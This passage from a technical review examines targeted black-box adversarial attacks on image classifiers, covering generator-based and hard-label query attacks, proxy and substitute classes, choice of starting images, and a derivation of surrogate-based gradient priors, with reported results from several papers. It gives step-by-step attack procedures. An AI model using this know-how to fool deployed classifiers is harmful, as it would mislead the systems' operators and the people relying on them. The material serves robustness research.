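Computing time also affects the choice. TTP needs a separate generator for each target class, and training took about 26 hours on one graphics card in the ten-class ESMA experiments, compared with about 23 hours for ESMA. Once trained, a generator takes very little time per image. Li and colleagues measured 7.8 milliseconds per image for their guided version and 543.5 for PGD. An attacker with a handful of images would usually need less computing time with an iterative attack, whereas training a generator would soon be worthwhile for one with thousands of images and a fixed target class.

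### Training data shared with the attacked model

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, object that many of these tests give the attacker information a real attacker wouldn't have. They call this data leakage and name TTP among the methods affected. In the main TTP tests, the attacked model and the surrogate were both trained on ImageNet's training set, and the 1,300 example images of each target class came from the same set. Someone attacking a medical or financial classifier would probably have no access to its training data.

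Tests with paintings answer only part of the objection. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP to alter paintings, the transfer rate from VGG-19 to the Wide ResNet fell only from 32.6% to 31.0%. The attacker therefore doesn't need original images like those the attacked model was trained on. But the target-class images and the surrogate still came from ImageNet, and the generator learns about the target class from them.

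Li and colleagues point out that an attacker knows the target label and can find pictures of it with an image search engine. That would supply images of common classes, but the attacker would still need a surrogate trained on the right data. Iterative attacks such as Logit need no images of the target class, but they do need a surrogate that recognises it, and in the tests above that surrogate had the same training set as the attacked model. The objection therefore applies to both approaches, though it affects generators more because they also need images.

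### Surrogates that lack the target class

The hardest case is a surrogate that has never learned the target class. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues look for a related class that the surrogate does know. They send ordinary images from each of the surrogate's classes to the attacked model and record its labels in a class correspondence matrix. If the attacked model labels many lizard images "snake", "lizard" can serve as a proxy class for "snake", and the attacker alters images to look like lizards to the surrogate.

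This preparation takes a few queries, so the method isn't strictly query-free. But it needs only the top labels for unaltered images, and the attacker does it once, before making any adversarial examples. The pattern of matches was much the same for attacked models with different architectures, and most matches were intuitive, so Inkawhich and colleagues think an attacker could often guess them without any queries.

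To test the idea, they grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then assigned 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to six attacked models. They compared an attack on the surrogates' output layer with one on the surrogates' internal features. For the feature attack, they trained small helper models that used features from several layers to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the proxy class. The attack then raised those estimates while moving the image's features away from the original's.

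| Target class | Proxy class | Output-layer attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |

The feature attack did far better than the output attack whenever the proxy was good. We would expect this if the surrogate's exact boundary around "lizard" is mostly unrelated to the attacked model's boundary around "snake", while both models respond to scales. However, both attacks ran for only ten steps, and the results for Logit suggest that a longer attack with a different loss might have narrowed the gap.

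A strong match in the matrix does not guarantee success. All five pairs in the table were among the strongest matches, but boats were almost useless for reaching "large vehicle". Success also depended on the original image. With lizard as the proxy for snake, the feature attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images.

The method also worked between much larger sets of classes, when the surrogates were trained on ImageNet and the attacked models were trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The feature attack reached "campsite" on 59.5% of images with "mountain tent" as the proxy, but "hot spring" on only 6.6% with "geyser" as the proxy. Both proxies seem equally sensible to a person, so an attacker who was guessing would not know in advance which one would work.

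Gonçalves and colleagues avoid proxy classes by using an image to specify the target class. Their generator, CD-MTA, takes the original image and any picture of the target class, and learns to give the altered image the same middle-layer features as that picture, in the same positions. It never uses class labels, so an attacker can target a class that was absent from its training. An attacker with one photograph of the target class therefore needs neither a matching label on the surrogate nor queries to find a proxy.

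The team trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the generator succeeded on 30.0% of images against a ResNet-50 and 5.7% against a ViT. GAKer, a competing generator that also takes a target image, succeeded on 11.1% and 2.3%. The 800 test classes were new to the generator, but the surrogate was pretrained on ImageNet, so its features had probably already adapted to them.

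Tests on other datasets remove that advantage. On a dataset with K classes, an attack that ignored the target image and always produced the same label would have a success rate of 1/K, so a useful attack has to beat that rate. On a dataset of 200 bird species, where 1/K is 0.5%, CD-MTA succeeded between 5.9% and 12.8% of the time, depending on the surrogate and the attacked model. On aircraft and car datasets, its success rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.1%. CGNC, which describes the target class with text instead of an image, scored about 0.5% on the birds, roughly the same as an attack that ignored the target.

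CD-MTA did less well on datasets with a few broad classes. With ten classes, chance is 10%. CD-MTA reached 15.7% to 19.3% on photographs of house numbers, 9.0% to 13.1% on CIFAR-10, and less than 7% on STL-10, another set of everyday objects and animals. An attacker can therefore learn something about a target class from one image and an unrelated surrogate, especially if the class has distinctive fine detail, but much less than from a surrogate trained on the class itself.

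## Where should a targeted attack start?

Queries let an attacker correct a surrogate's mistakes, but a hard-label attack cannot make much use of them until it has an image inside the target class. Ma and colleagues set the ray distance g(θ) to infinity for any direction that never reaches the target class. If a direction and all its neighbours have infinite ray distances, the attacker has no reason to prefer one to another. A single image inside the target class solves this problem, because the direction to it has a finite ray distance that the attacker can try to shorten.

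### Why random noise almost never supplies a start

Liu and colleagues could not use random noise to start targeted attacks with qFool, and a rough calculation suggests why. In their tests, the white-box attack DeepFool typically made VGG-19 mislabel an ImageNet photograph with a change of length 0.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A random direction has a typical cosine of only 0.0026 with the best direction, so if the boundary were flat, random noise would have to be about 390 times as long, or roughly 80. Noise that heavy is still possible, since the largest distance between two images, from all black to all white, is 388. But if the target class is five times as far away as the nearest wrong class, the noise would need a length of about 400, which is over that limit.

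Real boundaries are curved, so these lengths only indicate the scale of the problem. Heavy noise also destroys the features of the original photograph. The image then usually leaves its true class, but with 998 other wrong labels available, it is unlikely to land in the target class.

### Drawing a line to a real image

The usual solution is to borrow a photograph that already belongs to the target class. Liu and colleagues do this in qFool, as do Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, a hard-label attack that uses neither a surrogate nor an estimated gradient. The procedure has four steps:

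1. Choose a photograph x_t of the target class and check that the attacked model gives it the target label.
2. Mix it with the original image x by taking a weighted average of the two, x(λ) = λ·x + (1 − λ)·x_t, so that λ = 0 gives the target-class photograph and λ = 1 gives the original.
3. Run a binary search over λ to find where the mixture loses the target label.
4. Keep the mixture closest to the original that still had the target label.

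The result lies just inside the target region and looks like a double exposure of the two photographs. It costs about ten queries.

Binary search along the line between a target-class image and the original finds a point where the label changes, but not necessarily the one nearest to the original. If the line leaves the target region and enters it again closer to the original, the search can miss the nearer part. An attacker could reduce this risk by first testing a few evenly spaced mixtures of the two images.

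The starting photographs are far from the original. In nine qFool attacks on a picture of a school bus, the target-class photograph typically differed from the original by 35% to 46% of the full brightness range in each pixel value. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the difference is within about 3%. Binary search covers part of that distance, and the rest of the attack has to cover what remains.

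### Why the boundary cannot be treated as flat

Untargeted qFool can follow the perpendicular from a single boundary point only because the boundary is nearly flat there. Liu and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that boundaries curve very little near adversarial examples, which lie close to the original image. A mixture of two unrelated photographs is too far from the original for this evidence to apply.

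Treating the boundary as flat becomes much less accurate as the starting point gets farther from the original image. If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R, a flat surface that touches it at one point is off by about s²/(2R) at a distance s to the side. For a given angle between the perpendicular and the line from the original image, s is proportional to the distance from the original image, so a starting point ten times as far away makes the error about a hundred times as large. The boundary of the target class may also have corners, because it consists of pieces shared with different neighbouring classes, and the class next to the target at the starting point may not be the original's true class.

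Liu and colleagues therefore use the estimated direction only for a short step. From the boundary point P₀, the attack moves a small distance δ in the estimated direction ξ₀, further into the target region:

Q₀ = P₀ + δ·ξ₀.

The attack then draws a new line from the original image to Q₀ and searches along it for the boundary point P₁. Each round tilts the line slightly to shorten the distance to the boundary. The attack converges when the line meets the boundary at a right angle, since no small tilt would then shorten that distance.

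SurFree relies on flatness in a different way. It takes a random two-dimensional slice through the original image and the current boundary point, and tests points on the circle whose diameter joins the two. If the boundary is a straight line within the slice, its nearest point to the original must lie on that circle. When the two images are far apart, most of the circle is also far from the known boundary point, and the boundary may no longer follow the same line there.

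The comparisons by Ma and colleagues fit this account. In untargeted attacks on a ViT, SurFree had a mean distortion of 19.0 after 2,000 queries, compared with 25.3 for Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks, SurFree had the higher distortion, 53.1 compared with 41.9. The two methods differ in other ways, so flatness may not fully explain the reversal, but SurFree evidently loses much of its early advantage when it has to start from a distant image.

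### Choosing among real images

The simplest starting point is any photograph of the target class. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of photograph matters by attacking the school bus image from three randomly chosen photographs of each of three target classes. The table shows the mean squared difference from the original, first for the photograph and then for the adversarial image after about 100,000 queries.

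| Target class | Closest photograph | Middle photograph | Farthest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| French loaf | 0.159 → 0.00053 | 0.180 → 0.00079 | 0.182 → 0.00058 |
| Golden retriever | 0.122 → 0.00031 | 0.192 → 0.00071 | 0.211 → 0.00031 |
| Sunflower | 0.126 → 0.00071 | 0.155 → 0.00089 | 0.200 → 0.00036 |

The choice of photograph changed the final squared error by a factor of up to 2.5, or about 1.6 in length. The closest photograph was clearly the best start only for "French loaf". For "sunflower", the farthest one led to the smallest final change by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues suggest that two images with similar pixel values may still have different features. Some of the variation may also come from qFool's random sampling, since the table has only one run for each photograph.

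A gap that persists after 100,000 queries suggests that the attacks settled at different points on the boundary. *BOSH* (2019) describes this as a general weakness of hard-label attacks that make small local changes. These attacks move along the boundary until no nearby point is closer to the original, so the starting point affects which of many such points they reach. BOSH runs on top of existing attacks of this kind, and *BOSH* reports that it consistently leads them to smaller perturbations.

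An attacker could try several starting photographs, but it is hard to know which to keep. A binary search along the line from the original image to each of ten photographs would take about 100 queries in total and show which line reaches the target class closest to the original. That distance is more relevant than the distance from the original to the photograph itself, because it measures where the target region begins. But it describes only one line per photograph and may not predict where a long attack will end up. Running several attacks for a while and dropping the worst would give better evidence, but would waste the queries used on the dropped attacks.

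A surrogate could first rank possible starting points without any queries to the attacked model. The attacker would mix the original image with each of hundreds of target-class photographs, find where each mixture crosses the surrogate's boundary, and test only the most promising on the attacked model. The ranking would need some checking there because the rough agreement on distances found by Tramèr and colleagues was for leaving the true class, not for entering a chosen one.

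### Starting from an image made on a surrogate

An attacker can also create a starting image by changing the original until a surrogate gives it the target label. This image is usually much closer to the original than a photograph of the target class is, but the attacked model may not give it the target label.

The best evidence on targeted attacks comes from those that use the attacked model's output scores. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) made each candidate image by running 100 steps of PGD on an ensemble of surrogates. If the attacked model did not assign the candidate to the target class, they used it as the starting point for AutoZOOM or NES, two attacks that estimate gradients from scores. In the comparison runs, the same attacks started from the original image. The test was demanding because the target was always a class to which the model gave a very low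 probability.

The table shows the mean number of queries per successful attack, excluding images that transferred directly, so the savings come only from the starting point.

| Dataset | Attack | From the original | From a surrogate-made image | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 3,248 | 770 | 76% |
| MNIST | NES | 8,254 | 3,376 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 2,143 | 781 | 64% |
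| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,632 | 934 | 43% |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 45,166 | 31,174 | 31% |
| ImageNet | NES | 19,030 | 14,939 | 21% |

Including direct transfers makes little difference on ImageNet, where the average fell from 44,354 to 30,089 queries with AutoZOOM (32%) and from 18,797 to 14,430 with NES (23%). Both reductions are somewhat smaller than the "at least one third" stated in the paper's text for all undefended models.

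The attacked model assigned the target label to only 3.4% of the ImageNet candidates. The rest failed as transfer attacks, but starting from them still saved thousands of queries, so they must have contained information about how to reach the target class. On MNIST, the original image was the better start for at most 28 of the 1,000 images.

The choice of surrogates mattered more when the attacked model had a defence. Suya, Chi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against adversarially trained models. Starting points made on ordinary surrogates saved less than 4% of queries in three of four cases and about 17% in the fourth. On CIFAR-10, replacing the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones raised the saving from 3.8% to 20.5% for AutoZOOM and from 0.7% to 32.1% for NES.

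Suya, Chi and colleagues expect better starting points to also help attackers who get less feedback. That is plausible for untargeted attacks, but a targeted hard-label attack can only start from an image that already has the target label. On those ImageNet models, 96.6% of the candidates would have been invalid starting images.

An attacker could instead allow the surrogate attack a larger change, or keep going in the same direction past the failed candidate, and then trim any excess. *Curls & Whey* (2019) combines a surrogate attack with trimming. According to *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the first part of *Curls & Whey* adds a path that goes down the surrogate's gradient before going up, and keeps whichever path gives the smaller change. The extra path makes the images more varied and more likely to transfer. The second part moves the adversarial image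 towards the boundary to remove unnecessary distortion. The examples in *Curls & Whey* include targeted attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

### How long a better start keeps its advantage

In untargeted attacks on a ViT, starting from an image made with a surrogate model gave Prior-OPT only a temporary advantage over a random start. Ma and colleagues ran the same comparison with other pairs of models, again only in untargeted attacks. The table shows the mean distortion over 1,000 ImageNet images, with the random start first and the surrogate start second.

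| Attacked model (surrogate) | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 (Inception-ResNet-v2) | 49.279 / 22.852 | 9.426 / 8.896 | 4.027 / 4.548 |
| ViT (ConViT) | 26.649 / 8.688 | 7.632 / 5.595 | 3.754 / 3.511 |
| GC ViT (ConViT) | 39.497 / 16.949 | 12.320 / 8.251 | 4.453 / 3.961 |
| SENet-154 (ResNet-50) | 29.578 / 11.952 | 8.955 / 6.580 | 3.394 / 3.215 |
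| ResNet-101 (ResNet-50) | 18.355 / 4.932 | 4.190 / 3.273 | 2.158 / 2.107 |

An attacker with a small query budget would benefit from a starting point made with surrogate models. At 1,000 queries, it cut the distortion by more than half on every model in the table. It also raised the share of images within the distortion limit from 17.8% to 64.7% on Inception-v4 and from 26.2% to 83.6% on the ViT.

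The surrogate-made start had lost most of its advantage by 10,000 queries. On Inception-v4, the random start was already ahead at 4,000 queries (6.8 against 7.5). Of the eight models the team attacked, the surrogate-made start ended up worse only on Inception-v4 and the closely related Inception-v3.

The reversal on Inception-v4 depends on the attack as well as the start. On that model, the same kind of start still reduced distortion after 10,000 queries for three other methods: from 5.8 to 4.9 for Prior-Sign-OPT, a simpler relative of Prior-OPT; from 14.2 to 11.3 for BBA; and from 7.4 to 7.0 for SQBA. BBA and SQBA are other hard-label attacks that use a surrogate. All three methods finished with more distortion than Prior-OPT did from a random start. A good start helps a slower search more because an efficient search can make up for a poor start.

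A starting image close to the original may still lead the search to settle on a poor solution, as the *BOSH* account would predict. The success rates give some support to this. On the ViT, SENet-154 and ResNet-101, the surrogate-made start gave a lower mean distortion after 10,000 queries, but 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points fewer images met the distortion limit. The search may have stalled on a few images while improving on most. But the differences are only 3 to 5 images in 1,000, so they could also be chance.

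### What would change in a targeted attack

These results cannot show whether a surrogate-made start would beat a real photograph in a targeted attack. The untargeted tests compared the surrogate-made start with a random direction, whereas Ma and colleagues start every targeted attack from a training image of the target class. Such an image is far from the original but certain to have the right label.

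Transfer rates and distances suggest that a targeted attack could gain a lot by starting from a transferred image. The transfer-only attacks in the previous section could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, which limits the Euclidean length of the change to 24.3 at 224 × 224 pixels. Starting from a training image, Sign-OPT needed 5,000 queries to reduce its mean distortion on a ViT to 23.8. An attacker with a transferred image would therefore start at about the distance Sign-OPT reaches after 5,000 queries, and would need only one query to test whether the image has transferred.

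How often this would work depends heavily on the surrogate attack. L2T achieved a targeted transfer rate of 41.5% against a ViT, but the PGD ensemble of Suya, Chi and colleagues achieved only 3.4% against a DenseNet. The attacker could use a few queries to test several candidates from different surrogates, and fall back on a real photograph if all of them failed.

The saving would probably average less than 5,000 queries, even for images that transferred, because those images are likely to be easier and Sign-OPT would also have made faster progress on them. On the other hand, Ma and colleagues always chose the next class in the dataset's numbering as the target. Neighbouring ImageNet classes are often related, such as two breeds of dog, and a less similar target might take longer to approach from a real photograph.

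The advantage might also last longer than in an untargeted attack, because distortion falls more slowly in targeted attacks and a head start helps a slower search more. But the *BOSH* warning also applies here, and the three "sunflower" photographs show that the nearest start can lead to a worse result than the farthest.

### Sampling an image near the boundary

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, train a generator to produce images that are already close to the attacked model's boundary. The generator takes a class label and random numbers and produces an image of that class, whereas most surrogates take an image and predict its label. The generators in the previous section altered a given image, but this one creates new images, and the attack then looks for one that resembles the original.

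The generator's training has four aims. A second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic images. An ordinary classifier, trained to copy the attacked model's answers, is used to check that each image has the requested label. The same classifier is used to move images towards the boundary, where the requested class and its closest competitor score almost equally. The last aim is to spread the images of each class along its boundaries with all the other classes, so that they don't cluster next to one easy neighbour.

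For a targeted attack, the attacker then searches the generator's random inputs z for the picture of the target class t that is closest to the original x:

z* = argmin ‖G(z, t) − x‖.

When the attacked model returned only labels, the nearest picture succeeded as a targeted adversarial example for 54.3% to 64.3% of images on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, and for 53.5% and 56.5% on two CIFAR-100 classifiers. The best competing method reached 35.7% to 45.7%. Spreading the pictures along all the boundaries helped more when there were more classes. It raised targeted success from 43.1% to 56.5% on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, and from 49.9% to 54.3% on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16.

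Moraffah and Liu use the picture as the final adversarial image and do not test it as the start of a query attack. Their success rates may understate how often it would work as a starting image, because they count a picture as a success only if it is within the distortion limit. A starting image must have the target label but can be well outside the limit, since binary search and further queries could then reduce the distortion.

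The main drawback is the number of queries needed for preparation. The reported results use a training budget of one million queries to the attacked model. If a better start saved 5,000 queries per image, the attacker would have to attack 200 images to make up for the training queries. A quarter of the budget was enough to match the best of the competing methods that train a classifier on generated images. At the same saving per image, this smaller budget would lower the threshold to 50 images. The tests also used only 32 × 32 images with up to 100 classes, and producing realistic pictures near every boundary would be much harder for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

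## How is the boundary measured on a surrogate?

Once a targeted attack has a starting image, it has to tilt the ray from the original image so that the ray meets the target region sooner. Ma and colleagues use a surrogate to estimate which way to tilt. They measure how far along the ray the surrogate's boundary lies, then calculate how small tilts would change that distance.

### Measuring the distance

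For an original image x and a direction θ, the ray distance is

g(θ) = inf { λ > 0 : the model gives x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ the target label }.

Here "inf" means the smallest such distance λ, or infinity if there is none. Dividing θ by its length ‖θ‖ leaves only its direction, so doubling θ does not change g. Each model has its own ray distance in every direction. The attack tries to minimise the attacked model's distance and uses the surrogate's only as a guide.

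The attacker uses binary search to find the distance along the ray to the surrogate's boundary, starting from one point on the ray that has the target label and a nearer one that does not. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues stop when the interval has shrunk to 0.0001. From an initial interval of 50, the search takes 19 steps, each of which evaluates the surrogate once. They also switch off a faster arithmetic mode on their graphics cards because it caused large numerical errors, especially in attacks on vision transformers.

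A binary search along a ray may miss an earlier crossing into the target region, as it may on the line to a starting photograph. Checking for one on the attacked model would use up queries, but on a surrogate the attacker can test the whole ray in small steps before the search. For example, steps of 0.5 up to a distance of 100 need only 200 evaluations, which a graphics card can process in a few batches.

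The surrogate measurements add running time. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries on a ResNet-101, Sign-OPT took 112 seconds per image, while Prior-Sign-OPT, which adds a prior from a ResNet-50, took 240 seconds. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to obtaining the priors. Memory use rose by only about 11%.

### Turning the distance into a direction

To decide which way to tilt the ray, the attacker needs the gradient ∇g as well as the distance. The gradient points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest, so the attacker can reduce the distance by tilting the ray the opposite way.

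Binary search can't provide this gradient, because its result depends only on a series of yes-or-no answers. A tiny change to θ normally leaves all the answers the same, so differentiating through the search gives zero. The attacker could instead estimate the gradient by slightly changing the 150,528 numbers in θ one at a time and repeating the search after each change. At 19 evaluations per search, a single gradient would take about 2.9 million evaluations.

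Ma and colleagues avoid this by using the margin loss. If z_j is the surrogate's score for class j at the point x + λ·θ/‖θ‖, and t is the target class, the margin loss is

h(θ, λ) = max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t.

It is positive outside the target region, zero on the boundary and negative inside. The attacker can compute its gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate.

Let θ₀ be the current direction and λ₀ = g(θ₀) the distance that the binary search found. When the ray tilts slightly, the crossing point moves, but the margin loss at the crossing stays at zero:

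h(θ, g(θ)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with the chain rule gives

∇_θ h + (∂h/∂λ)·∇g = 0,

and therefore

∇g(θ₀) = −∇_θ h(θ₀, λ₀) / (∂h/∂λ)(θ₀, λ₀).

The numerator is the rate at which the margin loss changes as the ray tilts at a fixed distance, and the denominator is the rate as the point moves outwards along the ray. Suppose a small tilt lowers the margin loss by 0.1, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance. The boundary then moves about 0.2 units closer.

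The implicit function theorem makes this argument rigorous. Under certain conditions, the crossing distance is a smooth function of the direction near θ₀, so it has a gradient there even though the search that measures it cannot be differentiated.

The denominator is a single negative number wherever the ray is entering the target region. The gradients of g and h therefore point the same way, and the attacker can skip the division if only the direction matters. The attacker still needs the binary search because the gradient of h can be computed at any distance but is guaranteed to be proportional to ∇g only at λ₀.

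### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image has only two numbers and the original is at the origin. The surrogate's margin loss at a point x′ is 2 − w·x′, with w = (0.6, 0.8), so the boundary is a straight line. Since w has length 1 and is perpendicular to that line, the shortest distance from the original to the boundary is 2, in the direction of w. The current ray points along θ = (1, 0).

1. Along this ray, the margin loss is 2 − 0.6λ, which reaches zero at λ₀ = 2/0.6 = 3.33. This is g(θ).
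2. For any direction, h(θ, λ) = 2 − λ·(w·θ)/‖θ‖. Its gradient with respect to θ at the crossing is (0, −2.67). The first number is zero because making θ longer does not tilt the ray.
3. Moving outwards changes the margin loss at a rate of ∂h/∂λ = −0.6.
4. The formula gives ∇g = −(0, −2.67)/(−0.6) = (0, −4.44).

To shorten the ray, the attacker subtracts a multiple of this gradient from θ, which increases θ's second component and turns the ray towards w. With a step size of 0.1, the new direction is (1, 0.444) and the distance falls from 3.33 to 2.29. A step size of 0.3 gives (1, 1.33), which points along w, so the distance is at its minimum of 2. A step size of 1 turns the ray past w, and the distance is 2.19.

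The gradient is only accurate for small tilts. For the step of 0.1, it predicts a distance of 1.36, which is less than the shortest distance possible. An attacker therefore cannot rely on the gradient's length to choose the step size. Ma and colleagues choose it with a separate search on the attacked model.

The length of the gradient does have a simple meaning, though. If θ has length 1 and the ray meets the boundary at an angle φ from the perpendicular, then

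‖∇g‖ = g·tan φ.

In the example, tan φ is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and 3.33 × 1.33 gives 4.44. When the ray meets the boundary at a right angle, φ is zero and no small tilt would shorten the ray. When the ray only grazes the boundary, a tiny tilt can move the crossing a long way or make the ray miss the region.

### What the derivation assumes

Ma and colleagues prove the formula under four conditions:

- the margin loss is continuously differentiable, so its gradient has no sudden jumps
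- the original image lies outside the region whose distance the attacker is measuring
- the ray reaches that region, so g(θ₀) is finite
- the margin loss is still changing as the ray crosses the boundary, so ∂h/∂λ is not zero

They call these assumptions weak. Common networks are continuously differentiable almost everywhere, and ∂h/∂λ is zero only if a ray touches the boundary in an unusual way.

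The margin loss has corners where two classes tie for the highest score among the non-target classes. A ray is unlikely to hit a corner exactly, but tilting the ray by an ordinary amount can move its boundary crossing past one. The gradient computed before the tilt then describes a piece of the boundary that the tilted ray does not cross.

The proof must also rule out an earlier crossing created by tilting the ray. On the part of the ray before λ₀, the margin loss stays above some positive value, so a small enough tilt cannot bring it down to zero there. But the tilt may have to be very small. If the ray passes just outside another part of the target region, a slight tilt could suddenly shorten the distance from 40 to 25, and the gradient at 40 would not show this.

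The condition on the original image is easy to meet in a targeted attack, because the surrogate only has to give it some label other than the target class. An untargeted attack needs a surrogate that labels the original correctly. When Ma and colleagues attacked CLIP, they used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates labelled correctly.

In a targeted attack, the distance to the boundary is always finite on the attacked model, because the attack starts from an image in the target class and keeps only rays that reach that class. The search does not ensure that these rays also reach the target class on the surrogate, so the distance there may be infinite.

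### When the ray misses the target class on the surrogate

As the attack changes the ray's direction based on the attacked model, the ray may stop reaching the target region on the surrogate. The surrogate's distance is then infinite, and the formula cannot be used because there is no boundary crossing at which to compute a gradient.

This probably happens more often as the attack progresses. Early on, the crossing point looks like a mixture of two photographs, and another model may well recognise the target class in it. Later, the crossing point is the original photograph with a much smaller change fitted to the attacked model, and targeted changes fitted to one model often fail on another. Extending the ray may not help, because the slices that Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted suggest that many classes do not appear at any distance along a ray.

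Ma and colleagues deal with this by measuring the distance to a substitute class. The attacker already knows λ_f, the attacked model's distance to the target class along the current ray, and uses it as follows:

1. Move along the same ray on the surrogate to a distance of λ_f + 1 and read the label there. If it is not the true class, it becomes the substitute class.
2. If it is still the true class, search the surrogate's ray from 0 to 200 and take the first region with any other label.
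3. Find the shortest distance along the ray to the chosen region. This becomes λ₀.
4. Compute the gradient of the margin loss at λ₀, with the substitute class in place of the target class.

An attacker with several surrogates measures the boundary on each one separately. The attacker may therefore get a direction towards the target class from one surrogate and towards a substitute class from another, but the target class on the attacked model never changes.

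Ma and colleagues do not explain why they chose λ_f + 1, but the extra unit ensures that the attacker does not test the attacked model's own boundary point. On ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, one unit typically changes each number by only 0.26% of the brightness range. In targeted attacks on the ViT, Sign-OPT's average ray length was 42 after 2,000 queries, so one more unit makes little difference. By 20,000 queries the average was 8.3, and one unit adds 12%. On CIFAR-10, where Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful at a distance below 1, the extra unit more than doubles the length of a successful ray. The tested point may then lie well past the part of the surrogate's boundary that matters.

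The upper limit of 200 also suits ImageNet better than CIFAR-10. In the qFool tests, the target-class photographs would be about 136 to 178 away from the original at this image size, so the search would cover the whole line between them. On CIFAR-10, no two valid images can be more than 55.4 apart, so any region the search finds beyond that distance contains impossible brightness values.

### An invented ray

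Suppose the original is a photograph of a beagle and the target class is "bloodhound". The attacked model labels the current ray "beagle" up to 18, "basset" from 18 to 24, and "bloodhound" beyond that. So λ_f is 24, and the attacker reads the surrogate's label at 25. The table shows the results for three invented surrogates.

| Surrogate | Labels along the ray | Label at 25 | Class used | λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
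| A | beagle to 15, basset to 22, then foxhound | foxhound | foxhound | 22 |
| B | beagle to 31, then doormat | beagle | doormat | 31 |
| C | beagle to 20, bloodhound to 23, then basset | basset | basset | 23 |

On surrogate A, the substitute class is another breed of hound. The crossing at 22 separates "foxhound" from "basset", so the margin loss there does not include the beagle's score. Surrogate B still labels the image a beagle at 25, and the longer search finds an unrelated class.

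Surrogate C does not need a substitute class, because its ray reaches "bloodhound" at 20. An attacker who checks only the label at 25 would miss this, and so would a binary search between 0 and 25, since neither end has the target label. Ma and colleagues introduce the substitute class for rays that never reach the target class, but they do not specify in their procedure how the attacker checks for this. Testing the surrogate's ray in small steps would avoid using a substitute unnecessarily, and it would not use any queries.

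The phrase "shortest distance to the region" is also ambiguous. If a surrogate labels a ray "foxhound" at distances from 10 to 14 and again from 20 onwards, a search for the label would return 10, but a search for the region containing the point at 25 would return 20. The gradients at these two boundary points could be quite different.

### When another class gives a useful direction

The prior accuracy α is what matters for the attack. It is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient of the ray distance and the attacked model's, and it depends largely on which classes each boundary separates. On the attacked model, the ray crosses from "basset" to "bloodhound", so a surrogate's boundary helps if it involves either class.

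The simplified case used earlier for a straight change from the true class to the target class also works here, where c is again the cosine between the two models' gradients for the same class. For a given c, the cosine between the perpendiculars to the two boundaries depends only on which classes the boundaries share.

| Surrogate's boundary | Cosine with the attacked model's boundary |
|---|---|
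| Basset to bloodhound (the ideal match) | c |
| Basset to foxhound (surrogate A) | c/2 |
| Beagle to doormat (surrogate B) | 0 |
| Beagle to basset | −c/2 |
| Bloodhound to basset (surrogate C) | −c |

Surrogate A keeps half of the agreement because crossing either boundary means moving away from "basset". In practice it might keep more, since foxhounds and bloodhounds look alike and their gradients probably overlap. Surrogate B's boundary shares no class with the attacked model's, so in this simplified case its direction contains no information about the attacked model's boundary.

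The values are negative because the surrogate's direction raises the basset score, while the attack needs to lower it relative to the bloodhound score. Surrogate C's direction points the wrong way because the procedure measured where the surrogate's ray leaves the target class.

How much damage this does depends on how the attack uses the direction. A transfer-only attack would simply follow it. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024), which introduced SQBA, points out that such attacks cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient points to a region that is not adversarial on the attacked model. Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT test each direction on the attacked model and reverse it if necessary, so a cosine of −c is as useful to them as c. For these methods, the worst substitute class is one like "doormat", whose boundary is unrelated to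 the attacked model's.

The choice of substitute may therefore get worse during an attack. At first, the image at the far end of the ray resembles a photograph of the target class, and a surrogate that does not recognise that class will probably choose a similar one. Later, λ_f is much shorter and the image at λ_f + 1 looks mostly like the original. The surrogate is then more likely to choose a class that resembles the true one, or a label that models often give to distorted images, such as "jigsaw puzzle" in the tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

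The proxy classes that Inkawhich and colleagues tested, such as "lizard" for "snake", also suggest that similarity matters. They could choose the proxy in advance, but the procedure of Ma and colleagues is limited to whatever class lies on the ray. An attacker could combine the two ideas by scanning the surrogate's ray and choosing the class most similar to the target, even if it isn't the first one or the one at λ_f + 1.

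The attacker could also keep the target class and drop the boundary requirement, computing the margin loss for "bloodhound" on the surrogate at λ_f, whatever label the surrogate gives there. On surrogate B, the gradient would then compare "bloodhound" with "beagle", and its cosine in the simplified case would be c/2 instead of 0. However, this gradient does not describe a change in any distance on the surrogate, and if the target class scores far below the top class, its gradient may be less relevant to its boundary. This variant would still be a useful comparison for testing whether the substitute class is worth using.

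### How far the surrogate's directions lead on their own

Ma and colleagues ran targeted attacks that chose each tilt using only surrogate gradients, with no random directions. The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a GC ViT as the attacked model. The attacks that use surrogates are versions of Prior-Sign-OPT.

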